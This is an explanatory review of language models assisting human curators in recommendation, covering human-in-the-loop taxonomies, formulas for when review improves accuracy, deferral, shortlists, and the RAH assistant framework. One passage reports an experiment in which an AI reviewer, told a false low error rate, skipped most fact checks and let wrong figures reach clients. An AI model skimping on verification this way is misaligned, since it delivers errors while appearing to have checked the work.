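# Language models as assistants to human curators in recommendation

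## What it means for a language model to assist a curator

A recommender system selects a few items from a large collection, such as articles, songs or job seekers, and shows them to a person who has usually not asked for any of them by name. On many large services, software makes the selection alone. Other services leave it to a curator, a person such as a newspaper editor, playlist maker or recruiter who chooses what other people will see. Some curators now work with a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text. The model can read an article or a CV and produce a score, a summary or an explanation. It is an assistant as long as a person decides what to show.

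Leaving the decision to the curator can mean very different things. Take an editor who must pick 10 articles from 200 for tomorrow's newsletter. She may read all 200 and consult a model about two of them, or she may glance at the titles of ten that a model has already picked and approve them. Many people would call both procedures "human in the loop", although the editor decides far more in the first.

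### How a recommender works

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that most commercial systems share. It starts with a pool of items. A news organisation may produce all of its items itself, a music service gets them from publishers, and a social network lets users post them without prior review. Moderators and filtering software remove items that break the service's rules. A fast algorithm then reduces the rest to a set of candidates, the items that the system could recommend. On YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*.

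A slower and more precise model ranks the candidates. Raja, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models*, give this model three inputs: a list of numbers $x_u$ that represents the user *u*, a second list $y_i$ that represents the item *i*, and further facts $z_{ui}$ about the two together and their context. A function $f$, which the system has learned from data, turns the three into a single number:

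$$\text{score}(u,i) = f(x_u, y_i, z_{ui})$$

The score usually includes a prediction of engagement, meaning whether the recipient (the person to whom the service finally shows the recommendation) will click, share or keep watching. A last step compares the highest-scoring items with one another, so that five reports of the same storm do not fill the page, and the system shows perhaps ten. The recipient's responses become data for later rankings.

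A curator can intervene at any of these points. She can add sources to the pool, decide what the score should reward, choose from the ranked list, or rearrange the result. In a small operation like the newsletter, she may replace the ranking model entirely.

### Three people called "the human"

Research on recommenders uses "the human" for people in different roles. In *The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2024) call for human-centred systems, and by "human" they mean the user, who is the recipient. The RAH framework, in which a language model gives likes and dislikes to a recommender on a user's behalf, also has a recipient and no curator. Another role is the supervisor, who watches a system that runs by itself and steps in when something goes wrong.

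One person can hold two of these jobs. According to *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks* (2026), editors increasingly have to audit and steer the algorithms that distribute their work as well as edit, often without knowing why an algorithm picked an article. But applying findings about one role to another requires an argument. For example, a listener who rejects a song is the authority on her own taste, while a playlist maker who rejects it is guessing at the taste of others, and a supervisor may never hear it.

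The usual terms for these positions come from work on automation. In *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021), a person *in the loop* influences every decision cycle of a system. A person *on the loop* monitors the system and interrupts only as needed. When the person is *out of the loop*, the system carries out its task independently. *Key terms*, a glossary published by the Australian government, defines "in the loop" more strictly, as reviewing inputs and outputs and making the final decision. By that definition, the editor who approves ten titles without looking at the other 190 articles is hardly in the loop.

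*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), a review built on 134 studies, found that the terms for human involvement in AI are not standardised. One taxonomy it reports uses "over the loop" for people with power over a system's goals and constraints. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (PDPC, 2020), a guide from Singapore's data protection regulator, uses the same term for a driver who follows satellite navigation and can take over. The guide's standard example of a system with the human out of the loop is a recommendation engine. Because usage varies, it is safer to ask what the person sees in a particular design, what they can change, and when.

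### Five ways to divide the work

A curator can write a rubric, a set of criteria for scoring items, and have the model apply it. The newsletter editor might write that local consequences count for more than famous names, and get back 200 scores. She has decided what makes an article good. If the newsletter automatically takes the ten highest-scoring articles, she decides nothing further, but if she reads down the list, she can still override the model. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) tests this division of work in news curation, using models to rate articles on editorial values fixed in advance.

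Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, built a working example for a reporter who covers the use of generative AI in newsrooms. The reporter wanted leads to write about rather than articles to recommend, but the sifting is much the same. They prompted a model to extract possible leads from trade articles and rate each from 1 to 5 based on timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal. A daily run took about 12 minutes and cost about 15 US cents.

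The researchers first compared five OpenAI models' scores for 75 leads with the average rating of three human annotators. Depending on the model, between 72% and 92% of the scores fell within one point of the human average, and between 14% and 46% matched it exactly. Agreement was weaker in a week of live use. The reporter, who was also one of the researchers, rated a sample of 20 leads, and the model came within one point of those ratings 47% of the time. That percentage is a rough estimate because it comes from one person's ratings of 20 leads, so the pattern in the disagreements is more useful. The model overrated ideas that were technically new but vague, and underrated plain tools that a newsroom had actually put to work. Although the prompt named "impact" as a criterion, the model did not weigh it as this reporter did.

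Instead of scoring everything, the model can give the curator a shortlist to choose from. If an editor receives 30 of 200 articles, she decides which 10 of the 30 will run but has no say about the other 170. Much therefore depends on whether she can consider articles outside the list. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex, who may skip the shortlist from a matching model (not a generative language model) and search the CV database themselves.

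A curator who reads only a shortlist also can't see what the model left out. In the test by Hagar and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 missed 3 of the 75 leads, while GPT-4o with the same prompt missed 24, nearly a third. Engineers who build the first stage of a recommender deliberately let too many candidates through, since later stages can discard a poor candidate but cannot recover a missing one. The same reasoning favours a long shortlist, though it gives the curator more to read.

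Some designs reverse the order, so that the curator chooses and the model explains or checks. The editor picks her ten articles, and the model flags that two of them report the same event and that none covers health. She still makes every decision, including whether to change her selection. But she has to go through all 200 articles herself, so this design saves the least work.

An explanation can also be about another algorithm's picks. *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations* trains a network to predict clicks and then extracts readable rules from its weights, for instance about how recent an article is, so that editors can see what drives the ranking. That system is not a language model, and its rules come from the network that makes the predictions. A language model's explanation is additional generated text, which may sound reasonable but misdescribe how the score was produced.

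A fourth possibility is to let the model decide the clear cases and hand the doubtful ones to the editor. Banks do this when they approve ordinary card payments automatically and phone the customer about an unusual one. In a newsletter with ten places, the model might fill seven with articles that scored far above the rest, and send the editor 15 borderline articles from which to choose the remaining three. Someone, preferably the editor, also decides how doubtful a case must be before the model hands it over. The model is no longer an assistant when it fills the seven places, because no person chose those articles.

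Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, mention two possible triggers for human review: a model reports low confidence, or two models disagree. Neither catches a mistake that both models make confidently. They also warn that many models learn from very similar collections of web text, so their judgements may be highly correlated.

Finally, the curator's rejections can correct the system, much as marking messages as junk corrects a mail filter. When the editor strikes out four of ten suggested articles, the operator uses those rejections to revise the rubric or train the model further. The editor's decisions therefore also partly shape later selections, though less visibly. Faggioli and colleagues imagine a gradual version, in which a model begins with mild suggestions and improves them by learning from the person's decisions.

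A system that learns from an editor's corrections can misread her rejections. Suppose she drops a good article on flooding because yesterday's issue led with floods. Unless the system records her reason, it may learn that her readers do not want to hear about floods. This correction loop can run alongside any of the other arrangements, and a working service may well combine several, such as a rubric followed by a shortlist and then a final check.

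### The spectrum from manual to automatic judgement

People who build search engines faced the same question earlier, in a form that is easier to measure. To test a search engine, they need relevance judgements, which are decisions about whether a document answers a query. Human assessors have traditionally made these judgements. Faggioli and colleagues cite one evaluation from the TREC series in which assessors had to judge more than 86,000 documents for 50 topics. The work took over 700 hours and cost about USD 15,000, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document.

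Language models offered a cheaper way to judge relevance, and researchers began to lay out the options between all-human and all-machine judging. The *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a research meeting on how to test search and recommendation systems, gave percentages for the human and machine shares of the work. When a person judged from machine-written summaries, for example, the work counted as 80% human and 20% machine. These figures were not measurements (one pair adds up to 90%), and later versions dropped them. *Who Determines What Is Relevant?* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2024), a column in *Communications of the ACM*, set out four levels with eight ways to allocate the task. The right-hand column of the table below applies each of the eight to the newsletter.

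| Level | Who does what | 10 articles from 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | A person decides without any AI support | The editor reads the 200 and picks |
| Human judgement | A person decides; software highlights text or groups similar items | She reads the 200 sorted by topic |
| Model in the loop | A person decides from model-written summaries | She picks from 200 summaries |
| Model in the loop | Person and model each take the decisions they are good at | The model finds duplicates; she judges importance |
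| Human in the loop | Two or more models each decide; a person selects the better decision | She compares two proposed sets of ten |
| Human in the loop | A model decides and explains; a person accepts or rejects | She approves or strikes out each of ten |
| Human in the loop | Many models work like a crowd; a person controls the combined result | She sees how several models voted and settles the list |
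| Fully automated | A model decides without a person | The newsletter goes out unseen |

The labels do not match the definitions from automation research. In the column, "human in the loop" is the level next to full automation and includes designs where the person intervenes only when models disagree. Methnani and colleagues would describe such a person as "on the loop". Most people take "human in the loop" to mean an expert who decides with some help, but the column labels that arrangement "model in the loop".

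The scale also leaves out who set the criteria. An editor who spends a week on a rubric and then lets the model pick the ten articles is in the bottom row, although her values shape every issue. Her junior colleague would be two rows higher for approving, without scrutiny, a list scored on someone else's rubric. Relevance to a query is also narrower than a curator's choice, since two editors may disagree about the ten best articles without either having misread one.

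*Who Determines What Is Relevant?* concludes that understanding at the time did not justify leaving relevance judgements to models alone. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, which weakens the worry about plain errors. Other objections in the column apply however good the models are. A model used as judge would probably favour answers from systems built on the same model. If automatic judgements became better than human ones, it is unclear how anyone could tell, because human judgement is the standard of comparison.

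### Why some builders want a curator and others do not

One reason to keep a curator is that someone must be accountable for a misleading front page or an unfair list of job seekers, and a model cannot be. But Methnani and colleagues argue that a person may be present and still lack the information or power to affect the outcome. They say meaningful control also requires that a decision can be traced to someone who knows of the responsibility and accepts it. An editor who approves ten titles in twenty seconds meets that requirement only formally.

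Taste is another reason, though it is harder to define. The three annotators in the newsroom study by Hagar and colleagues agreed only slightly to fairly, with Cohen's kappa values between 0.03 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If experts differ this much, a model that reproduces their average does not capture any one expert's taste. A publication with a distinct voice may want one editor's judgement because it differs from the average. But the low agreement can also be an argument against relying on a curator, since the choice of articles may depend a good deal on who is on duty.

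Curators are also useful where a service has little behavioural data. A common older method, matrix factorisation, predicts a user's interest in an item as $\hat{r}_{ui} = p_u^{\top} q_i$, the product of two lists of numbers, one for the user and one for the item, that the system learns from past responses. An article published a minute ago has no past responses, so its list is empty or arbitrary. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and news services face it daily. An editor can read the new article and judge it, but so can a language model, which is why Raja and colleagues present such models as a remedy for cold start. This third argument therefore supports having a reader at the start of the process, but that reader no longer clearly has to be human.

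The first argument for automation is volume. At the pace of the TREC assessors, one person could get through the 200 articles in about an hour and forty minutes but would need many lifetimes for YouTube's catalogue. Speed is also a reason to automate when a story changes by the hour. *Autonomous Editorial Systems and Computational Investigation with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes replacing the editor in such cases with software that groups reports of the same event, detects what is new, assesses importance and updates the published result.

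Personalisation is probably the strongest reason to leave individual lists to software. An editor picks one set of ten items for everybody. A service that wanted a different ten for each of 100,000 readers would need a million choices per issue, too many for any staff to review one by one. A curator in such a service has to work on the rubric or the pool instead.

How much is lost without a human curator depends on the stakes. PDPC considers an online shop that recommends food products and finds full automation acceptable, because a wrong suggestion does little harm and the customer can decline it. The customer then does part of the curator's job, but can reject only what the shop displays. In recruitment, the person with the most to lose is often the job seeker whom the system never put on the list.

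## When human review should improve recommendations, in theory

An editor who checks a model's suggestions can improve them, leave them as they were, or make them worse. The outcome depends on how often the model is right, how often she keeps its right suggestions, and how often she corrects its wrong ones. Suppose each of the 200 articles is either suitable or unsuitable for the newsletter, the model marks it as one or the other, and the editor checks every mark.

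### The condition for a yes-or-no decision

Let $m$ be the share of the model's suggestions that are right, $c$ the share of the wrong ones that the editor corrects, and $f$ the share of the right ones that she spoils by overriding them. A final decision is right if the model was right and she left it alone, or if the model was wrong and she corrected it. Accuracy after review is therefore

$$A = m(1-f) + (1-m)c$$

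Without her, accuracy would be $m$. Her review helps only if $A$ is greater than $m$, which comes down to

$$(1-m)c > mf$$

Review improves the marks only if the curator corrects more of them than she spoils. Suppose she catches half of the model's mistakes, so $c = 0.5$. If the model is right 90% of the time, 20 of its 200 marks are wrong and she corrects 10. Spoiling 10 of the 180 right marks would cancel that gain, so $f$, the share of right marks she spoils, must stay below about 5.6%. If the model is right only 70% of the time, she corrects 30 of the 60 wrong marks. Review then helps as long as she spoils fewer than 30 of the 140 right ones, or about 21%.

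*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to an experiment in which people judged used-car prices with advice from GPT-5.1. The advice was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw the advice without further detail corrected 43.8% of the wrong suggestions but wrongly changed 32.2% of the right ones, which gives an accuracy of 61.8%. At that rate of correction, they needed to keep $f$, the share of right suggestions wrongly changed, below 14.6% to do better than the model.

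An operator cannot tell from the number of overrides whether review improves accuracy. The share of suggestions that an editor overrides is $(1-m)c + mf$, where the first term is the errors she corrects and the second is the correct suggestions she replaces with wrong ones. The benefit of review is the first term minus the second. With a model that is right 90% of the time, 20 overrides in 200 suggestions could raise accuracy to 100% or lower it to 80%. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give an example with a wider range. If a model is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

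It also matters why an editor overrides too much or too little. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates losses from following a model at the wrong overall rate from losses because a person cannot tell its good advice from its bad. An editor who overrides at random has $c = f$. If she does this to 10% of the marks from a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy drops to 82%. Asking her to be more sceptical would raise $c$ and $f$ together and make things worse. She needs to be selective, and the condition shows by how much:

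$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

If 90% of the model's suggestions are right, a curator must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong suggestion as a right one to improve the recommendations. If 70% are right, she only needs to be a little over twice as likely.

### What happens as the model improves

A better model leaves the editor fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. The table keeps her correction rate at 50%.

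| Model accuracy | Wrong marks in 200 | Review helps only if she spoils fewer than | Most that perfect review could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 21% of right marks | 30 percentage points |
| 90% | 20 | 5.6% | 10 points |
| 95% | 10 | 2.6% | 5 points |
| 99% | 2 | 0.5% | 1 point |

Her correction rate is unlikely to stay at 50%, though. Human inspectors miss rare faults disproportionately often, so an editor who has approved 99 sound suggestions in a row is less likely to notice that the hundredth is wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that checking very accurate output can therefore take more effort.

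A curator may also decide that checking is no longer worth the effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who chooses how much effort to spend on each task. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, better AI improves the joint result because she moves her effort to where it helps more. If she overrates the AI, she reduces her effort too much, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. Underrating the AI only slows the gains. The central result is derived mathematically, without measurements of real workers.

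*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests the same mechanism with a language model as the reviewer. When the prompt put a draft's error rate at 3% but the true rate was 30%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through. The experiment does not measure how readily human editors would skip checks because of a similar false belief.

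Paying reviewers for accuracy does not easily solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a reviewer who spends effort $e$, catches an error with probability $q(e)$, and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If the model errs with probability $p$, accuracy is $1 - p(1 - q(e))$, which is the formula above with $f = 0$. Even in this favourable case, an employer who pays only for observed accuracy must pay more and more to keep the reviewer trying as the model improves. If the model is right 99% of the time, an editor who stops checking lowers accuracy from perhaps 99.5% to 99%, and her employer would have to check a great many issues to notice.

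### Better than the model, or better than both

An editor can meet the condition and still do worse than she would without the model. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time, and she corrects half of its mistakes but changes a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy after review is 78%, eight points better than the model alone. If she is right 85% of the time when she reads the articles unaided, the suggestions lower her accuracy by seven points, and the pair falls short of complementarity, which requires it to beat both the model alone and the editor alone.

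The curator can always get her 85% by ignoring the suggestions. To do better, she has to defer to the model when it is right and she is wrong, which is hard because she doesn't know which cases those are.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of earlier experiments, defines human augmentation as a combination outperforming the person alone, and human-AI synergy as it outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone. On average, the review found augmentation but no synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI. Combinations did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second estimate is based on 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures,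 and the human checks on their work were small.

One way to protect an editor's judgement is to ask for it before she sees the model's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a design in which a person and a model judge separately and a second person settles their disagreements. If all three are right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the first two agree on the right answer in 64% of cases and disagree in 32%. The second person settles four fifths of the disagreements correctly, so the final answer is right almost 90% of the time. The design beat ordinary advice across ten datasets. But people and models tended to agree when the model was wrong, and the second person never reviews the mistakes they share. An editor and a model that read the same misleading press release may well make the same mistake.

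### The shortlist ceiling

With a shortlist, the editor no longer sees every article. Assume that 20 of the 200 articles are good and that the model's shortlist of 30 contains 14 of them. However carefully she reads the shortlist, she can find at most 14 of the 20 good articles, or 70%. If she recognises 90% of the good articles she reads, she finds 12 or 13.

If a model shortlists 14 of 20 good articles, that may be plenty for a newsletter with ten places, unless the best story of the day is among the six it left out. At the same rate, a recruiter who wants to contact every qualified job seeker would never see 30% of them. Those job seekers are also unlikely to be a random sample, because the same model left them all out, perhaps for the same reason.

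Now let the editor search outside the list. If $r$ is the share of good articles on the shortlist, $s$ the share of the omitted good ones that she comes across, and $a$ the share she recognises when she reads them, then she finds

$$a\,[\,r + (1-r)s\,]$$

of all the good articles. If she reads half of the remaining 170 at random, she comes across three of the missing six on average, and her expected total rises from 12.6 to 15.3. That is 85 extra articles for fewer than three finds, whereas the first 30 produced more than twelve. Random reading is therefore a poor way to fill the gap. A search by topic or place could do better, provided it does not rely on the score that buried the articles in the first place. The recruiters at Jobindex can search in this way.

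A shortlist can also help an editor by removing articles she would have chosen wrongly. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies an algorithm that shows *k* of *n* items to a person, who picks one. Suppose A is the best of three articles, B the second best and C the worst. The algorithm ranks them C, A, B and the editor ranks them B, A, C, so each alone would pick the wrong article. If the algorithm shows the editor only its top two, C and A, she picks A because her mistaken favourite, B, is gone.

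Their main proof uses the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order:

$$P(\text{ranking}) \propto e^{-\phi \cdot (\text{number of pairs in the wrong order})}$$

A higher $\phi$ means a more accurate ranker. Donahue and colleagues prove that if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and rank independently, they are always more likely to choose the best item together, using a shortlist of two, than either is alone. The gain can be small. For three articles and $\phi = 1$, the formula gives each of them about a 67% chance of picking the best article when working alone, and about 69% when working together.

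The result reverses if the editor takes the algorithm's order as the truth and departs from it only by chance. She and the algorithm together then always do worse than the algorithm alone, for any shortlist that leaves something out. With weaker anchoring, short lists can still help. To reduce anchoring, an operator could show the shortlist in random order and without scores, though the editor would lose any information the order contained.

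With three items and a shortlist of two, a more accurate person gains from a somewhat less accurate algorithm over a fairly wide range of accuracy gaps, but a more accurate algorithm gains from a person only when the person is almost as accurate. Under this theory, the curator's final pick should seldom help as models become better than curators at finding the single best item. A related method, the prediction set, varies the length of the list with the model's uncertainty.

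### Letting the system decide what the curator sees

Researchers call it deferral when a model hands its doubtful cases to a person. The condition for review to help, rearranged, says when it should happen:

$$m < \frac{c}{c+f}$$

An editor who corrects half of the model's wrong marks and spoils a tenth of its right ones should review only articles where the model's chance of being right is below about 83%. Suppose the model is 95% accurate on 140 easy articles and 70% accurate on 60 doubtful ones. Alone, it gets 175 of the 200 right. If the editor reviews everything, the total falls to 170, but if she reviews only the doubtful articles, it rises to about 180. This assumes she is as good on doubtful articles as on easy ones, which may be wrong, since articles that confuse a model can also confuse an editor.

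Early systems passed on a case whenever the model's confidence was low, and counted the same fixed penalty each time. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores who receives the case. In their example, a model is bad at detecting a form of melanoma without pigment and passes such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should decide despite its doubts. Their method, learning to defer, trains the model to reduce the errors of the whole system:

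$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(Y_i, M_i) + s_i\,\ell(Y_i, D_i)\big]$$

For each case $i$, $s_i$ is 1 if the system defers to the person and 0 otherwise. $Y_i$ is the right answer, $M_i$ is the model's answer, $D_i$ is the person's answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mistake. If the person is equally reliable on every case, the method reduces to the older one with a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues tested it on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, so whether their gains would hold with real people depends on how closely the simulation resembles them.

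Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together, one that makes predictions and one that decides whether the model or the expert should predict. Their method needs only samples of the expert's decisions, which a newsletter could take from past issues. But Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, showed that earlier methods can fail to find a good division of labour between model and expert even when a perfect one exists. They also proved that finding a good one is computationally hard in general, even when both functions are simple linear rules.

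Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, added a fixed budget of human effort. They tested an image classifier, not a language model, on eye photographs that doctors grade for damage from diabetes. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone about 4%. When the algorithm graded the images it handled well and the doctors spent their time on the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, which freed time for several doctors to look at the same difficult image. An editor with 100 minutes to review 200 articles gains in the same way, because leaving 140 of them to the algorithm gives her 100 seconds for each of the rest instead of 30.

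To divide the work like this, a system needs estimates of both the model's error and the person's error for every case, but the estimate for the person is often missing. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) deliberately assumes that reviewers are always right. Under that assumption, $c = 1$ and $f = 0$, the threshold rises to 100%, and only the budget limits how much a person should review. Real reviewers are less reliable on the cases such systems send them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. When the model's suggestion was wrong, they adopted it 61% of the time.

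### Sending people parts of a case

The newest version of the idea splits each case between the model and a person. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, have a language model rate every item on a fixed set of factors, then ask a person about only a few of those factors. In the newsletter, the model might rate all 200 articles for timeliness, clarity and local consequences, and the editor would judge only the local consequences.

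Their rule ranks factors by multiplying two quantities. The first is how strongly the human judgement of a factor, beyond what the model's ratings already predict, bears on the final outcome. The second is how much that unpredicted part varies from item to item. If the model rates every article two points too high for clarity, software can subtract two points, so a large gap between model and editor is not in itself a reason to ask the editor. But if the model gives every article the same rating for local consequences, software can't correct the ratings, and someone has to read the articles.

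Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with ten factors per paper and ratings from GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They predicted each paper's average reviewer score on a scale from 1 to 10. With GPT-5-mini's ratings alone, the prediction was off by about 0.70 points on average. Using human judgements on all ten factors reduced this error to 0.481, and combining the model's ratings with human judgements on three factors reduced it to 0.475. Sending people the factors with the highest expected disagreement worked clearly worse.

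No reviewer worked under this system. A language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews. The same reviews supplied the scores to predict, so Tan and colleagues consider the figures optimistic. The rule also chose the same three factors for every paper: support for claims, originality and significance. A venue could therefore adopt that list without an algorithm. The rule never chose ethics, because at most 3.8% of reviews discussed it and a rule based on variation cannot detect a concern that rarely comes up. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such factors and that a random sample of cases gets a full human review.

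### What attention costs

Review takes time even when it changes nothing. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and an editor corrects half of its mistakes but spoils 2% of its right answers. Over 200 articles, she adds between six and seven right decisions. If she spends half a minute on each article, as the TREC assessors did on each document, each added right decision takes about a quarter of an hour of review. That is little time for a recruiter who would otherwise overlook a qualified nurse, but a lot for someone checking a list of food products. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) includes the burden of review when choosing who sees a case, with a separate cost for each expert and case.

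Review takes people time even when a model flags the likely errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on food-aid payments in the United States, assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors, so a system that finds more errors also produces more false alarms for people to read. Reviewers also spend time on real errors that they fail to fix. In one design, a flagged case gets no ordinary review afterwards, so those errors remain. Similarly, an editor who recognises that an article is a bad choice must also find a better one for the repair to count towards $c$.

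An operator who wants to skip human review has to know how often the model is wrong, and unreviewed suggestions provide no evidence of that. *Counting the Bandages* offers a rule of thumb. If skipping review is acceptable below an error rate $q$, the operator should first complete about $3/q$ audits without finding an error. A 4.5% limit would require 67 clean audits on the same kind of task, and the count would restart for a new model or subject.

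### Can weak oversight make small failures compound?

In a recommender that learns from a curator's decisions, one mistake can lead to others. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* that this makes weak human oversight a danger in itself. They use "cascade" to mean a series of apparently trivial failures that build into a serious one.

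People who work on recommender systems often check data quality early in the process, and they may introduce errors there. If they do, the system learns poor associations. Its recommendations look acceptable at first but get worse over time, and the cause is hard to trace. As evidence that people fall short, Kennedy and colleagues cite a European Commission study on discrimination in which human overseers made the correct decision only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals first.

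The paper is a three-page position piece with no data or simulation, and its evidence on overseers comes from fields other than recommendation. The "half the time" figure also does not show that oversight did harm, since an editor who catches half of a model's mistakes is useful if she spoils few of its right answers. None of the paper's three settings (education, social media and online shopping) includes a documented cascade that began with a human reviewer. In one example, Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. That is a serious imbalance, but it concerns where the company put its resources rather than what a reviewer did.

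A small calculation shows what the argument needs. Let $E_t$ be the number of errors in the system's training data in round $t$. The curator removes a share $c$, each surviving error produces $g$ errors in the next round, and $n$ new ones arrive:

$$E_{t+1} = g(1-c)E_t + n$$

If errors multiply by $g$ each round and a curator catches a fraction $c$ of them, they grow without limit only if $g(1-c)$ is at least 1. With $g = 1.5$ and four new errors per round, a curator who catches half of the errors keeps the total below 16, while one who catches a fifth lets it pass 100 after ten rounds. Weak oversight can fail to stop a cascade, but it is still better than no oversight unless the curator adds more errors than she removes or her presence persuades the operator to drop other checks. The argument depends on how fast errors multiply, which Kennedy and colleagues do not estimate for any real recommender.

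It is most plausible where the curator works from a shortlist that a model adjusts based on her choices. If the model wrongly treats her rejection of one flood story as a sign that her readers dislike the subject, flood stories disappear from the shortlist. She can't correct the mistake because she no longer sees the articles that would reveal it, so $c$ falls to zero for this error. The random full reviews that Tan and colleagues recommend would show her some of those articles again.

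### Where the formulas stop applying

These calculations all treat mistakes as equally bad. In principle, this is easy to fix by weighting the errors. Raghu and colleagues multiply the algorithm's errors by a weight so they count for more than a person's. A recruiter could likewise give more weight to wrongly rejecting a job seeker than to wasting an interview, though she would have to justify the weight she chose.

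The formula is harder to apply to matters of taste. If two playlist makers disagree about a song and neither is mistaken, then $m$, $c$ and $f$ have no values. Researchers can substitute something else for the right answer, as Tan and colleagues do with the average reviewer score, but the formula then measures agreement with the average. An editor hired for her unusual judgement would appear to spoil right answers when she used it.

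The formulas also treat items one at a time, and the theory of Donahue and colleagues assumes a single best item, but a newsletter is a set of items. Suppose the model picks ten good articles, three of them about the same storm, and the editor replaces one of the three with a slightly weaker piece on health. Judged item by item, she has replaced a right answer with a wrong one, though most readers would probably prefer her version. Treating the whole list as one decision doesn't solve the problem, because 200 articles allow more than 20 quadrillion different sets of ten and nobody can say which of them is correct. It is still possible to show recipients her list and the model's side by side and ask which they prefer.

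## Simulations of assistants on recorded ratings

The easiest way to test an assistant is to replay old ratings. Researchers hide some of the ratings people gave to films or books years ago and check whether a model given the rest can predict them. They can run a thousand simulated assistants without recruiting anyone. But because nobody sees the recommendations during such a test, researchers can't learn from it whether people would accept, override or ignore them.

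Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RAH! & RecSys-Assistant-Human*, tested an early framework in simulations on recorded ratings. RAH stands for recommender system, assistant and human, with the assistant placed between the other two. The human receives the recommendations and is not a curator, so the assistant filters items for the same person whose taste it learns.

### How RAH works

The assistant consists of five agents, each of which is GPT-4 with its own instructions. The Perceive agent adds background to an item, such as a plot summary and tags for a film. The Learn agent reads what the recipient did (a like, a dislike, a rating or a comment) and writes down tastes that could explain it. It has to consider why some people might like the item and others might dislike it. The Act agent takes these tastes and an item, generates the comment the recipient would write, and predicts a like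 or a dislike.

In the Learn-Act-Critic loop, the Act agent predicts the recipient's action from the tastes on file, and the Critic agent compares that prediction with what the recipient did. If the Act agent predicts a like for a film the recipient disliked, the Critic suggests what went wrong, the Learn agent rewrites the tastes, and the Act agent tries again until the prediction matches. A match shows that the tastes can be used to reproduce an action the system already had on record, which is a weaker result than predicting a new one.

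Over time the list of tastes fills up with repetitions and contradictions. The Reflect agent merges the repetitions and splits contradictory tastes into more specific ones. If a contradiction remains, the agent asks the recipient about it.

The assistant receives recommendations from several services and passes only some of them on to the recipient. It also receives the recipient's likes and dislikes and selects which to forward to the services. It can add likes and dislikes of its own, called proxy feedback.

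Shu and colleagues illustrate this with a parent who usually watches films with a child. The parent dislikes *The Incredibles* and comments that it is too dark for children and too childish for adults. The assistant notes a preference for family films and a dislike of violence and heavy, dark material. The recommender then suggests three films:

- *Coco* looks like a good match, so the assistant passes it on.
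- *Ironman* is a doubtful case. The assistant passes it on as well, to learn from the parent's reaction.
- *Batman: The Dark Knight* looks unsuitable. The assistant holds it back and sends the recommender a "dislike" on the parent's behalf.

The parent can correct a mistake about *Coco* or *Ironman* by rejecting the film. For *Batman*, the parent has delegated both the choice and the feedback to the assistant and sees neither, so if the assistant is wrong, the recommender learns something false about the family. RAH resembles the division of labour in which a model settles the clear cases and leaves the doubtful ones to a person.

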